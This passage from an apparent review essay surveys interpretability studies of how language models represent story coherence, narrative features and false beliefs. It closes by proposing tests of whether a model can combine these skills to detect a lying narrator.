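A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) used pairs of stories, one coherent and one incoherent, such as a story in which Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. A probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity, reliably told the two kinds apart. The models' own ratings of the stories didn't separate them satisfactorily, and models that reason at length before answering did little better.

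This resembles what psychologists found by timing readers, who slow down at a contradiction whether or not they would mention it. But the slowing is part of how people read, whereas a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to events that clash with a character. That is a bad sign for detecting unreliable narrators, because one of the signals Riggan listed is a gap between a narrator's conduct and professed principles.

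Researchers can test whether a model uses one of its parts by removing that part. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this with the parts of three small models that respond to stories. They used ratings from 1 to 5 of how storylike thousands of short passages were, based on the characters, the sequence of events and the world described. They then looked for features (patterns of activity that a separate program had extracted from each model) that were more active in more storylike passages. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 1,211, about 0.1% of the total.

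Removing these features changed what the models wrote. When told to write a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama described a rider who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it produced advice on how to repair a bicycle. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of texts, each with one text from a model without its narrative features and one from a model without the same number of random features. They did not know which was which, and in 78 pairs they judged the text from the model without its narrative features less storylike.

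Removing the narrative features also affected understanding. On an English test of choosing the sensible ending for a four-sentence story, it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. The extra drop was smaller on questions about blog narratives, at 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama, and there was no clear extra drop on elementary science questions.

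Liu and colleagues also tested a suggestion that models make things up the same way they tell stories. If so, removing the narrative features should make models more truthful. Compared with removing random features, removing the narrative ones raised scores by 2.8 and 2.5 points on a test of common misconceptions, but slightly lowered them on a test of whether models keep to supplied facts. The researchers call the results mixed. They didn't test whether any feature responds when a narrator is wrong, and some of the features seem to respond to little more than punctuation.

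*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how models answer questions about false beliefs, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, with some checks on Gemma 2 27B. It traces the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Heads in the middle layers track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer.

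The first group isn't specific to minds, since it also works on false photographs, such as a picture of a room taken before someone moved the chocolate, and on tasks without natural language. The researchers leave open whether the models have additional machinery for beliefs. As its title indicates, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* attributes the separation to how a model directs information, not to separate stores for beliefs and facts.

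A narrator's account, like a belief or a photograph, can differ from the world, so the same heads might respond to it. Researchers could check by comparing the heads' activity on the waiter's story and on the matching version with a reliable narrator. However, the false-belief and photograph tasks state both the representation and the facts, while a model reading the waiter's story must first infer the facts.

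### From the parts to the whole

Suppose a model is tested on four of these skills and succeeds at each on 90 per cent of stories. It will succeed at all four on 60 per cent of stories if it fails at each skill on different stories, on 66 per cent if the failures are independent, and on 90 per cent if it always fails on the same stories. The existing tests use different texts, so their scores can't show which figure is right.

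Tests of separate skills also specify which skill to use. A model that finds plot holes when asked to look for them may not look for them when asked what the customer ate. Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that a model would fail the whole task, either. A model that can't say which sentences conflict may still answer that the customer went hungry.

Researchers could learn more by testing the separate skills and their combination on the same story, asking each question in a separate conversation. They could ask whether any of the waiter's sentences conflict, what he wants his listener to believe, and what happened to the hamburger. A model that answered the first two correctly and the third wrongly would have the separate skills but fail to combine them.

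Blaming the right person needs a test of its own. The same contradiction could appear once in the waiter's words and once in the words of an impersonal narrator who has no reason to lie:

> The customer ate the whole hamburger and walked out without paying. The waiter scraped it into the bin, black as a boot.

Most readers would suspect that the author made a mistake here and that the waiter lied in the original. A model that explained both the same way would have noticed the contradiction without considering who was speaking.
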